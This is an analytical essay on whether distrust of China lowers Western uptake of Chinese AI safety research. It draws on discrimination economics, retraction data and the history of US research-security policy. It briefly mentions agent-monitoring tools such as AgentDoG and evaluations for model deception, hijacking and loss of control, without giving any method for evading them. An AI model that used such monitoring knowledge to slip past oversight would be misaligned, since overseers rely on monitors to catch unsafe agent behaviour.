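# How geopolitical suspicion shapes the uptake of foreign AI safety research

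## The question, and AI safety research outside the West

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system acts against the wishes of the people running it. The field developed mainly in the United States and Britain. Chinese researchers now publish dozens of safety papers a month, and other groups work in Singapore, Japan, South Korea and India. A safety finding is of little use until others read it, check it and act on it. The United States and China regard each other as rivals in AI, so it matters whether readers in one country judge findings from the other on their merits or discount them because of where they came from.

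An engineer in California who builds AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, might come across a paper from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. The paper presents AgentDoG, a program that watches an agent, flags unsafe behaviour and diagnoses where the risk came from. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter issue from the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, the researchers argue that AgentDoG beats GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro at this diagnosis. They have also released the models for anyone to download, along with a test set of 500 human-verified agent interactions.

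The engineer could run the models and find out, but that might take days, and there are many other papers to read. In practice, the engineer decides in the first couple of minutes, while looking at the abstract and the affiliation. How much should "Shanghai" count for in those minutes? An engineer who believes the paper must still decide whether to use it. Some of AgentDoG's models belong to the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that in November 2026 the Trump administration was weighing new disclosure requirements for US companies that use Chinese-developed models.

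### Terms

Alignment research is the branch of AI safety that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers in other branches test systems for dangerous abilities, harden them against attack, or try to explain what goes on inside them (interpretability).

Uptake means that people other than the authors read a finding, cite it, test it, build on it or use it in policy. One of these can happen without the others. People can cite a paper without ever trying to reproduce it, and a company can adopt a method without citing anyone.

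An origin discount is a lower rating, or fewer citations, for work from one country than for comparable work from elsewhere. "Comparable" means alike in the features the investigator measured, such as topic and year, so calling a gap an origin discount doesn't imply a particular cause.

A disparity is any difference in outcome between groups. A bias is a difference that group membership itself causes and that quality does not justify. If a conference accepts 30 of every 100 British submissions and 20 of every 100 Chinese ones, the ten-point gap is a disparity. If the gap shrinks to four points when the papers are matched on quality, differences between the papers accounted for six points, and bias may account for the other four. Some or all of those four points may instead reflect something that reviewers rightly cared about but the matching missed. Matching can also hide bias if it uses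 the reviewers' own scores to measure quality, because any prejudice in those scores is then counted as a difference in quality.

### Three explanations for low uptake

Suppose Chinese safety papers do get less attention abroad than similar American ones. One explanation is that readers unfairly distrust the papers because they distrust China. If so, the gap should grow with political tension, and work of the same standard from the same lab should get less attention after a round of sanctions than before it.

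Another explanation is that the discount is warranted. Work from a given country may be less reliable on average, and readers who have no time to check each paper may adjust for that. If so, the gap should disappear when quality is equal.

The remaining explanation is distance. Readers abroad do not know the authors, do not read the language, and were not at the conference. If distance is the cause, the gap should vanish for authors with foreign ties, such as a doctorate from California or a co-author in London. *Nathan Goes to China*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about a two-week visit in July 2026, describes the host's visit to the launch of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The slides credited American and British safety groups as prior work, but the host could afterwards find no English-language coverage of the event. American readers never heard of the launch,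 so they can hardly have distrusted it. Meanwhile, one large Chinese technology company was running an AI agent that reads American safety discussion and files a daily report on it.

These predictions don't separate the explanations cleanly. Political tension also reduces visas and joint projects, so it increases distance as well as suspicion. Authors with foreign ties may have had better training or more money, and their ties may reassure a suspicious reader, so if the gap disappears for them, that fits all three explanations to some degree. More than one cause can also operate at once. A comparison with countries that are distant from American readers but not rivals would help. If American readers discount Japanese and Korean papers as much as Chinese ones, suspicion of a rival state probably explains little of the gap.

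### Who does the research, and how much

Most of the non-Western output that anyone has counted is Chinese, and the main counts come from Concordia AI, which keeps a database of safety papers with substantial Chinese authorship. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reports an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the preceding six months, up from six a month in the seven months before that. The 2026 edition, published on 14 July, reports 57 papers for April 2026, up from about 36 for June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

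The monthly count grew more than ninefold in about three years, from six papers to 57. The comparison is inexact because the two recent figures are for single months and the earlier ones are averages. The 2024 edition was also limited by design to papers on large models and on AI models for scientific research, which left out a good deal of safety work on smaller systems.

For comparison, the host of Cognitive Revolution guessed that the US and the rest of the English-speaking world produce between 50 and a few hundred safety papers a month. That range is too wide to support a ratio, but it suggests that China produces a substantial share of the world's safety papers.

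The 2026 edition identified 28 key research groups, up from 11 in the 2024 edition. Twenty of the 28 were at universities, and Shanghai AI Lab contributed to roughly one paper in ten. To qualify in 2024, a group needed a researcher who was among the last two or three authors (usually the senior ones) on at least three papers. If that threshold hasn't changed, some of the increase is due simply to the larger number of papers.

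Peking, Tsinghua and Fudan universities have established AI safety groups. At Peking University, Yang Yaodong has worked on alignment, including methods for using weaker models to correct stronger ones. Huang Minlie leads safety work at Tsinghua. At Fudan, a team around Yang Min, head of the computer science department, builds automated safety tests for agents.

Chinese AI safety research is concentrated in universities because China has no nonprofit sector comparable to that of the United States, where a few people with an unpopular idea can set up an organization with money from one wealthy donor. Much of the Western field began that way. EconoTimes cites the writer Nick Corvino, who described independent Chinese safety researchers as having "basically no money", though no available figures show how much such groups receive. The typical Chinese author is therefore a professor or student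 on an ordinary academic career track, and an independent research group in Berkeley may not find a Chinese counterpart.

Two Chinese bodies outside the universities matter for uptake abroad. Concordia AI publishes in English as well as Chinese, and its staff take part in international work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia among its contributors, and a Concordia delegation briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco in October 2026. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which is called a research network in Chinese, launched in February 2025. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, according to an early study by the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

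Elsewhere in Asia, governments have set up AI safety institutes. Singapore designated a centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute in 2024. Japan and South Korea opened institutes the same year, and India announced one in January 2025 that spreads its work across partner institutions. Concordia's database covers only Chinese authors, so it doesn't show how much these countries publish.

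### What *anquan* covers

English distinguishes AI safety, which concerns harm an AI system might cause, from AI security, which concerns protecting the system from attack and theft. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. Concordia AI writes "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear, as does translator Jeffrey Ding in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. American and Chinese experts have also written a joint glossary with parallel definitions of AI terms in national security, last updated in January 2026, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

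A glossary can clear up the overlap between safety and security, but political content is harder to deal with. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that must approve any public AI model, released standards under the *anquan* label. The standards, which Alex Colville of the China Media Project has examined, require developers to guard against 31 main risks. Violations of "core socialist values", such as "undermining national unity", come first on the list. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. One of the bodies behind the standards helped write a set of sample questions that treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

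Colville then asked three approved Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave stock answers that named no programmes, while Alibaba's Qwen3 named some and praised government efforts. This is one question put to three models, and the sample questions supplement the standard and are not part of it. Still, it shows a problem for foreign readers, because a model that deflects the Uyghur question would do well on a test built from those sample questions, while most readers in California would call the same answer a failure. The political element may also be growing. Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reported on a July 2026 study by two research groups, which found political requirements increasingly embedded in China's technical standards for generative AI.

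Chinese safety scores do not all measure censorship. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank that tests AI models, added a "frontier safety" category to its benchmark. It covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains, which a British or American safety institute would also test. The new category sits alongside an older one for content safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). Research benchmarks can also be mixed. FLAMES, from Shanghai AI Lab, tests for both ordinary harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. Because a single overall score on such a test combines the two, it is of little use to a foreign reader, who may learn a good deal more from the scores by category.

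The question matters in practice because Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Lab, also chairs the national working group on AI safety standards that China set up in March 2026. At the group's first meeting, he proposed exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. Countries would have to do this category by category, since few foreign governments would accept a test for core socialist values as a safety test.

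### The sceptical view, in 2023 and since

Some people doubt that Chinese talk of AI safety means much. A writer living in China made this argument early, in a 2023 post on an English-language forum about AI risk. Some Western readers had taken a new Chinese guideline on AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit the technology. The writer called the guideline a public-relations statement that nobody in China was discussing, and argued that regulating AI at home is a weak sign of willingness to hold back in a race. The writer also argued that a line about AI risk in a Peking University paper proves little, because Chinese scientists know which phrases help to get a paper published in the West. The writer knew of only one group in the country doing technical alignment work, and its founder was paying for it himself.

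The post cited no sources, as one commenter complained. Its count of research groups looks too low even for the time, since Concordia AI listed 13 in October 2023. (Concordia's criteria were looser then, and it later dropped five of the groups for publishing too little relevant work.) The argument about sincerity is harder to dismiss, but it applies more to promises than to papers. A pledge's value depends on the signatory's sincerity, but anyone can run AgentDoG, and whether it works doesn't depend on what its authors privately think about AI risk.

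Much has changed since then, and it is no longer plausible that nobody in China is discussing AI safety. The evidence includes the growth in papers, the new association and the standards group. In July 2026, Xi Jinping used his opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to call for faster progress on safeguards against loss of control. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that the two governments agreed to an official AI dialogue in September. By October, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had a new safety department, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

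It is less clear how high a priority AI safety is in China. In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* still asked whether the new association was a serious commitment or mostly talk. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but rated it a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

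The sceptics' best evidence now concerns companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine had results available at or before launch. The firms may have run tests that they never published, and counting every release makes companies that put out many minor versions look worse. Still, a reader who trusts a Chinese company's model less because the company has disclosed nothing about its safety is responding to a real lack of disclosure. This is a poor reason to trust a paper from Fudan or Tsinghua less, since its methods and results are published.

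## When an author's country is evidence about a finding

A reader who trusts a paper less because of its country of origin may be reasoning correctly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much the country should matter and how quickly it should stop mattering. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a reader gives a typical result from country A a 60% chance of being true, and one from country B a 40% chance. An independent team then reruns the experiment. True results pass this test 90% of the time, and false ones pass 10% of the time through luck or shared mistakes. Out of 100 results from country B, 36 of the 40 true ones pass, and so do 6 of the 60 false ones. So 36 of the 42 results that pass are true, or 86%. For country A, the figure is 54 out of 58, or 93%.

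| What the reader has to go on | Belief in a result from A | Belief in a result from B |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| A quick skim, which 60% of true and 40% of false results survive | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| One successful rerun | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Two successful reruns | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| One failed rerun | 0.14 | 0.07 |

The gap starts at 20 points, then falls to seven after one successful rerun and to about one after two. The second rerun counts in full only if it is independent of the first. If both teams used the same faulty test set, the second adds little. Skimming the paper barely narrows the gap. Country therefore matters most when nobody checks the result, as when an engineer has only an abstract, an affiliation and two minutes. The hard part is knowing where the starting values of 0.6 and 0.4 come from.

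### Dislike and inference

*Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) surveys economists' work on a similar problem in hiring. In Gary Becker's 1957 model, some employers dislike employing members of a group and will give up profit to avoid it. In Edmund Phelps's 1972 model of statistical discrimination, employers have no such dislike. They want productive workers but have only an imperfect signal of who is productive, so they treat group membership as extra evidence.

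Kenneth Arrow objected to Gary Becker's theory of discrimination on the grounds that prejudice reduces profits, so competitors without it should take over the market. That competitive pressure is probably weak in AI safety, because a company that ignores a good foreign monitoring tool doesn't bear all of the harm when its AI agents misbehave.

Phelps's model comes down to a weighted average:

estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × group average

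Here w is the share of the variation in the signal that reflects real differences in quality. Suppose papers from both countries have an average quality of 50 out of 100. The reader knows the labs in country A and can tell their good work from bad, so w is 0.8. For country B, w is 0.4. A paper that looks like an 80 then gets an estimate of 74 if it comes from A and 62 if it comes from B. A paper that looks like a 20 gets 26 from A and 38 from B, so weak papers from B benefit.

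Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain pointed out in 1977 that these gains and losses cancel, leaving both groups with an average of 50. They therefore denied that Phelps had described discrimination against a group. The groups' average rewards do differ when rewards aren't proportional to the estimate, for instance because the employer dislikes risk. Attention to papers is a more extreme case. If the reader opens only papers with an estimate above 70, a paper from A has to look better than a 75, and a paper from B would have to look better than a 100, so the reader opens nothing from B. Distance alone is enough to produce this result, even though the two countries' papers are equally good and the reader has no prejudice.

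Statistical discrimination can also make the belief behind it true. In Arrow's account, workers who expect employers to overlook their skills have less reason to acquire them, so the employers' low opinion becomes accurate. Likewise, a lab in Shanghai that expects no foreign reader to notice a careful replication might skip it. Foreign readers would then be right, on average, to discount work from such labs, but everyone would be worse off than if those readers had started with a better opinion.

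The belief behind a discount may also be wrong. Onuchic describes work by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg in which evaluators reason from mistaken averages, and work by Bordalo and colleagues in which people exaggerate a real difference between groups into a stereotype. A discount is warranted only if the belief behind it is roughly accurate. Better information about the individual paper should shrink a discount based on inference, whether or not the inference is accurate, but leave a discount based on dislike mostly intact. One audit of peer review at a machine-learning conference suggests that the discount there was based on inference.

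### When the discount is unfair

Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define a bias as an unjustified direct causal effect and a disparity as a direct or indirect causal effect that includes a bias. On these narrower definitions, a gap that the author's country did not cause would be neither.

Traag and Waltman use the example of *Griggs v. Duke Power*, an American court case about an employer that required a high-school diploma the business did not need. Race affected who had a diploma. By their definitions, the company had a diploma bias, which produced a racial disparity in hiring without any racial bias in the hiring itself. Something similar could happen with papers. Suppose an American researcher reads only the work of people met at conferences, and the United States refuses visas to some Chinese authors without good reason. The researcher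 has no bias against China, but the visa refusals create a disparity against Chinese authors in what the researcher reads.

Traag and Waltman add that whether a direct effect is justified is an ethical question, which data can't settle. The question is difficult when a reader applies an accurate statistical discount, because the discount is right on average but leads the reader to believe a sound paper from country B less than an equally sound one from country A. Using the discount to decide what to read first seems defensible. Applying it is much harder to defend once the reader has the methods and results at hand.

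The philosopher Miranda Fricker offered another test in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). A speaker suffers testimonial injustice when a hearer gives their word less credibility than it deserves because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. Prejudice in Fricker's sense resists contrary evidence, so an innocent mistake doesn't count. A reader who starts at 0.4 on decent evidence and moves to 0.86 after a successful rerun has therefore done the author no injustice of this kind. On these invented numbers, one additional rerun more than makes up for the lower start. But a reader who keeps asking for more reruns, and asks only Chinese labs, has probably done the author an injustice.

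A related complaint is that any discount for origin commits the genetic fallacy, the error of rejecting a claim because of where it came from instead of what supports it. The complaint is right about a mathematical proof that the reader can follow line by line. But readers can check only part of most safety papers this way. They have to take the researchers' word for the rest, so the researchers' reliability is part of the evidence. Anyone can run AgentDoG, for example, but readers have to trust that its developers didn't leave out comparisons that went badly.

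People already treat a source's stake in the answer as evidence about its findings, and medical researchers have measured the effect. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%), against 85 of 106 trials with mixed funding (80%). Both groups had some industry money, so the figures don't compare industry with independent research. A Cochrane Collaboration review did, and found that sponsored studies reported more benefit and less harm, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that the 2017 update included 75 studies of more than 8,000 trials and agreed with earlier reviews.

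The pattern has exceptions. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of statins, the cholesterol drugs, reported larger effects when they had no industry funding. The industry-sponsored papers still drew favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though with so few papers the difference may be due to chance.

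The comparison with drug companies supports trusting a finding less when its author has a stake in the result, and an author's country only sometimes creates one. A drug company gains if its drug looks good. A Chinese author has a similar stake when the finding concerns a Chinese product or a question on which the Chinese government has taken a position, just as American company researchers have a stake in their employers' products. But being Chinese doesn't give anyone such a stake in whether a method for monitoring agents works.

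### Retractions and paper mills

People who defend giving less weight to research from China usually start with retractions. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, counted 46,087 retractions at ten publishers since 1997. Authors with Chinese affiliations appear on 64.8% of the retracted papers, compared with 16.5% of the publishers' total output.

Retraction is rare everywhere. *Geographical Disparities in Research Misconduct* (Sebo and Sebo, 2025) found 37,858 retractions among 79.6 million papers from 1996 to 2023, a rate of 0.048%. The rate was 0.17% for China and highest for Ethiopia, at 0.35%. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Deteriorating environment* reports a *Nature* analysis of the years 2014 to 2024 that put China's rate at 0.3%, three times the world average. RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* puts China's rate at 0.39%, below those of Saudi Arabia and Pakistan.

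The difference between a retraction rate of 0.1% worldwide and 0.3% for Chinese papers can't justify lowering a belief from 0.6 to 0.4. Most bad papers are never retracted, but even if journals everywhere retracted only one in twenty, 6% of Chinese papers and 2% of the world's would be bad. That four-point gap is a fifth of the 20-point drop in the example.

Retractions also depend on who checks the papers. According to Oppenlaender, Hindawi retracted 320 of every 10,000 papers it published, while Elsevier retracted four. Much of Hindawi's total came from a purge after a new owner took over. *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* notes that a retraction sometimes means a responsible author corrected an honest error.

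Paper mills, businesses that write fake papers and sell places on the author list, are a stronger argument. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a classifier on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted mill papers, then ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers. It flagged 36% of those with a Chinese first author (177,907 of 497,672) and 2% of those with an American first author. If every flag were correct, that 34-point gap would more than justify the invented discount.

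Scancar and colleagues calculate that if one cancer paper in ten really comes from a mill, about 30% of flagged papers are false alarms. It's also unclear how much the classifier is picking up an ordinary Chinese style of scientific English. The genuine papers in its training data included only 101 from mainland China, all from four elite journals. Of the mill papers it missed, 90% were Chinese, which Scancar and colleagues take as some reassurance that it doesn't over-flag Chinese papers. But roughly nine in ten of all the mill papers in the validation data must have been Chinese, because Chinese authors wrote 47% of the papers in that data, half of the papers came from mills, and few of the genuine ones were Chinese. The true gap between the two countries in cancer research is probably large, but its size is unknown.

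This may apply less to a safety paper from Tsinghua or Shanghai AI Lab, because the problem is worst in hospitals. Seven of the ten institutions with the highest retraction rates in *Nature*'s analysis were Chinese hospitals or medical schools. Jining First People's Hospital had the highest rate, with 5% of its papers retracted. Its doctors needed publications to get jobs and promotions, although research was not their main work.

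Computer science also has a high retraction rate, about ten times that of physics (17.4 against 1.7), according to *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025). Much of that seems to come from bulk retractions of conference proceedings. The ACM, a computing society, made 347 of its 354 retractions in a single quarter of 2021, when it withdrew the proceedings of two conferences over compromised peer review. The leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) don't publish through any of Oppenlaender's ten publishers, and much safety work appears only as preprints. Retraction counts therefore give almost no information about AI safety research in China or in America, since a lack of retractions is weak evidence of reliability in a field where nobody investigates.

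### Rewards, censorship and company interests

AI researchers also face pressure to publish. Chinese universities paid cash bonuses for papers in indexed journals until the science and education ministries told them to stop in 2020. Chemistry World reported that the government ordered a national review of misconduct after Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles with Chinese co-authors in 2023. Promotion still depends heavily on publishing, as it does in American universities. A doctoral student at a strong AI group, whether in China or in Berkeley, has plenty of reason to overstate real results but little reason to buy a fake paper.

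State control over publication is more specific to China. In April 2020 CNN reported that Chinese universities needed central government approval before submitting papers on the origin of the coronavirus. A rule like that mostly affects which results appear, so a foreign reader has reason to doubt a reassuring Chinese paper on a politically sensitive subject and to infer nothing from the absence of alarming ones. There is much less reason to doubt a method for detecting deception in language models. A finding that a flagship Chinese model is dangerous might well be sensitive, though there is no good evidence on how often officials have blocked such work.

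American companies filter their research as well. According to The Next Web (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish studies, to protect its commercial edge. The report cited seven current and former scientists at the lab. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) compares technology companies with tobacco firms and argues that a company can mislead without fabricating anything, by publishing the benefits of its products and keeping quiet about the harms. University researchers aren't fully independent of companies either. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) notes that those who study language models rely on companies for data and computing power. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a prominent article on AI policy did not disclose industry ties held by five of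 its seventeen authors.

Evidence about individual labs is better than any of these averages, and some now exists for Chinese companies. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and reproduced the company's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The model looked about two months behind the best American ones on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's own selection. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported similar results. Two of Z.ai's scores held up, but on a software test that CAISI had never published, the model did much worse than Z.ai's claims implied.

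So the reported numbers that CAISI checked were accurate, but the choice of tests was flattering. That justifies some doubt about a company's overall claims for its own model, but very little about a specific figure. CAISI also has a stake, as an agency of the rival government. It did commit to its test suite before seeing the results, and it ran the models on its own servers, but Chinese researchers can't inspect its private tests. It also reported a finding in Z.ai's favour, that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than other open-weight models, which anyone can download.

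Flattering comparisons are common outside China too. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models from developers in several countries. Only eight included reruns of the competing models under the same conditions, and only 19 of 73 claims to a new technique came with a controlled test of it. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. The strongest open models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American, so this understatement could be an effect of openness, country or both.

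### Why a mistaken discount can last

Readers check the papers they already expect to be good, so they may never discover that their prior is wrong, as they eventually would if they checked papers at random. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (Komiyama and Noda, 2020) models a series of firms that each hire whoever looks best on past data. If early bad luck makes a minority group look worse than it is, firms stop hiring from it and get no new data to correct the error. This happens even though nobody in the model is prejudiced and each firm acts sensibly in its own interest.

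Scarce attention makes this worse. In a model by Bartoš and colleagues that Onuchic describes, an employer who rejects most applicants reads the favoured group's applications more closely, because a good candidate is more likely to be there, and rejects good candidates from the other group by default. Field experiments that Bartoš and colleagues ran with employers and landlords fitted the model. A researcher facing hundreds of new papers is in a similar position to that employer.

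Safety tools may be especially prone to the trap. Onuchic also discusses a model by Bardhi, Guo and Strulovici that separates jobs where the news is mostly good, such as research, from jobs where it is mostly bad, such as night watchman or airline pilot. In the first kind, a small initial preference for one worker soon corrects itself. In the second, the favoured worker keeps the job until something goes wrong, and the other may never be tried. An agent monitor does a job of the second kind. If a company installs an American monitor and no disaster follows, nothing prompts it to try AgentDoG.

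Research has an advantage over hiring, because a paper wrongly ignored in California can still get a fair test in Beijing or Singapore. This helps only if the Californian reader believes the test. Komiyama and Noda propose subsidising exploration, or temporarily requiring firms to interview at least one minority candidate for each opening. The equivalent for papers would be to rerun the experiments from a random sample of the distrusted country's papers. In the invented example, about 58 of 100 reruns would succeed if 60% of country B's results were true, and about 42 if the reader's estimate of 40% were right. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, so a hundred reruns, shared among several labs, would be enough to show whether the discount was deserved.

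## Research-security rules from the Cold War to 2026

Scientists who want to test each other's results across a border need visas, money, data and somewhere to publish, and governments regulate all of these. Research security is the usual name for government and university rules meant to stop a foreign state from stealing, misusing or steering research. These rules can restrict people, money, equipment, publication or reading, and their effect on uptake depends on which they restrict. A ban on reading foreign papers would stop uptake, while a visa refusal only makes a reader in California less likely to have met the author.

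### Keeping fundamental research open

In August 1982 the US Defense Department had more than a hundred unclassified papers withdrawn from an optical engineering conference in San Diego because it feared what Soviet scientists might learn from them. Weeks later a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, published its findings on such restrictions on publication in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

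The panel accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, much of it militarily useful, and that Soviet intelligence gave assignments to some exchange visitors. But it found that universities and open publication accounted for very little of the loss. Its worry about campuses was the know-how that visitors pick up by working in a laboratory for a long time, which published papers mostly don't convey. It also argued that openness gave Americans access to Soviet science and that controls would slow American research, so it preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy".

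The panel recommended no restrictions at all on university research unless the technology met four conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

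For the few unclassified projects that met all four, the government could exclude nationals of designated countries from the project, though not from the campus or its classes. It could also ask to see manuscripts and would have 60 days to request changes, but could not order them.

Most AI safety research would fail this test. AI develops quickly enough to qualify, but a method for catching misbehaving agents gives a rival's army no obvious benefit. The United States also isn't the only source, because Chinese groups now publish so much safety research. The difficult cases are results with a large capability externality, meaning they also make AI systems more powerful. For instance, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably would also make it more useful to an army.

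Three years later, the Reagan administration made openness official policy in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), covers fundamental research, defined as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The products of this research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency funding the research must classify it, and must decide whether to classify it before awarding the grant.

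Scientists had lobbied for this. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial in *Physics Today*, called the directive a milestone in a debate that had begun in 1976. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a careful reading revealed a loophole. The directive does permit any restriction found in "applicable U.S. Statutes", and Congress has since passed several such restrictions.

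NSDD-189 is still in force, but it protects a smaller share of AI safety research than it did of physics in 1985. It covers federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, while companies fund and conduct much of American safety research themselves. Company papers have a separate protection, because US export rules generally don't apply to information its owner has published. Neither protection addresses Americans' use of foreign research. The 1985 drafters worried about what Moscow might learn from American research and had no reason to ask whether Americans would use Soviet findings.

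### The Wolf Amendment and the China Initiative

In April 2011 Congress barred NASA and the White House science office from using their funds for any bilateral activity with China unless Congress specifically authorised it. Representative Frank Wolf of Virginia added the clause to a spending law, and Congress has renewed versions of it every year since. Later versions allow exceptions if the agency certifies in advance that the activity carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology.

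The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the science office had broken the law within weeks of its passage by spending about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials. NASA staff then read the clause more broadly than Wolf, its sponsor, did. In 2013 they turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on planets outside the solar system, including some who worked at American universities. American astronomers threatened a boycott. Wolf wrote to NASA that the clause covered bilateral dealings with the Chinese government, not conferences of that kind, and NASA let the scientists apply again.

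The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft. It never published a definition of a China Initiative case, so outsiders had to compile their own counts. *MIT Technology Review* identified 77 cases with 148 defendants by December 2021. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Another 23 concerned what prosecutors called research integrity, which mostly meant failing to tell a university or funding agency about ties to China. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, but that figure understates how prosecutors did in court because the defendants included hackers and others abroad whom the United States never arrested.

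The government's record in the research cases was worse than its overall record. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022, after learning that his grant application hadn't required him to disclose the affiliations they had charged him with hiding. Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee stood trial on charges of hiding a post at a Chinese university from NASA. The post was relevant to his NASA grants because of the Wolf Amendment. The jury could not agree, and the judge later acquitted him. A jury convicted Franklin Tao of the University of Kansas on four counts, but the trial judge threw out three and an appeals court reversed the fourth in 2024.

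Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general who ended the Justice Department's China Initiative in February 2022, said he had found no sign of prejudice in its decisions. But he thought that grouping cases under one country's name had created a harmful impression that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Prosecutors still bring such cases without the label.

### From prosecution to disclosure

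During the China Initiative, the National Science Foundation asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, how serious foreign influence on American research was. JASON's *Fundamental Research Security* (December 2019) found that the problem was real but that nobody had measured its extent well. The group advised the government to reaffirm NSDD-189 and not to place new controls on fundamental research. It also recommended that universities treat undisclosed foreign commitments as breaches of research integrity and investigate them as they would other misconduct.

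In January 2021, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which directed funding agencies to require standard disclosures of outside jobs, funding and foreign affiliations. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must also run a research-security programme, with training and rules on foreign travel. The Biden administration kept the memorandum and wrote the detailed guidance.

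Congress gave research-security rules more legal force in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which makes researchers ineligible for federal grants while they belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". Such a programme is run by China or another named country and pays people to do things such as transfer intellectual property or hide the arrangement from their employer. Universities must also tell the National Science Foundation about gifts and contracts of $50,000 or more from these countries. Under the act, agencies' policies on talent programmes generally may not forbid researchers to publish, speak at international conferences or take part in open exchanges.

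Equipment falls under separate rules. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Washington has sanctioned hundreds of Chinese universities and companies, so they cannot legally buy a wide range of advanced American technology. The main instrument is the Commerce Department's Entity List, whose members can receive controlled American goods and technology only under licence. Anyone can still read a listed university's papers, and published methods are usually outside the list's scope, but the list may affect the research itself. A safety group without the best chips will tend to run smaller experiments, which can make its findings less useful to a company with larger models.

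### The case for the rules

Supporters of these rules argue that the United States and China don't exchange research on equal terms. American taxpayers fund research that anyone can read, while the Chinese government pursues a policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian laboratories are meant to help the armed forces. China's intelligence law also obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work if asked, so on this view even an honest Chinese colleague may be unable to refuse. Undisclosed contracts are a more ordinary wrong, because a funding agency that doesn't know about a researcher's second salary may pay for the same work twice.

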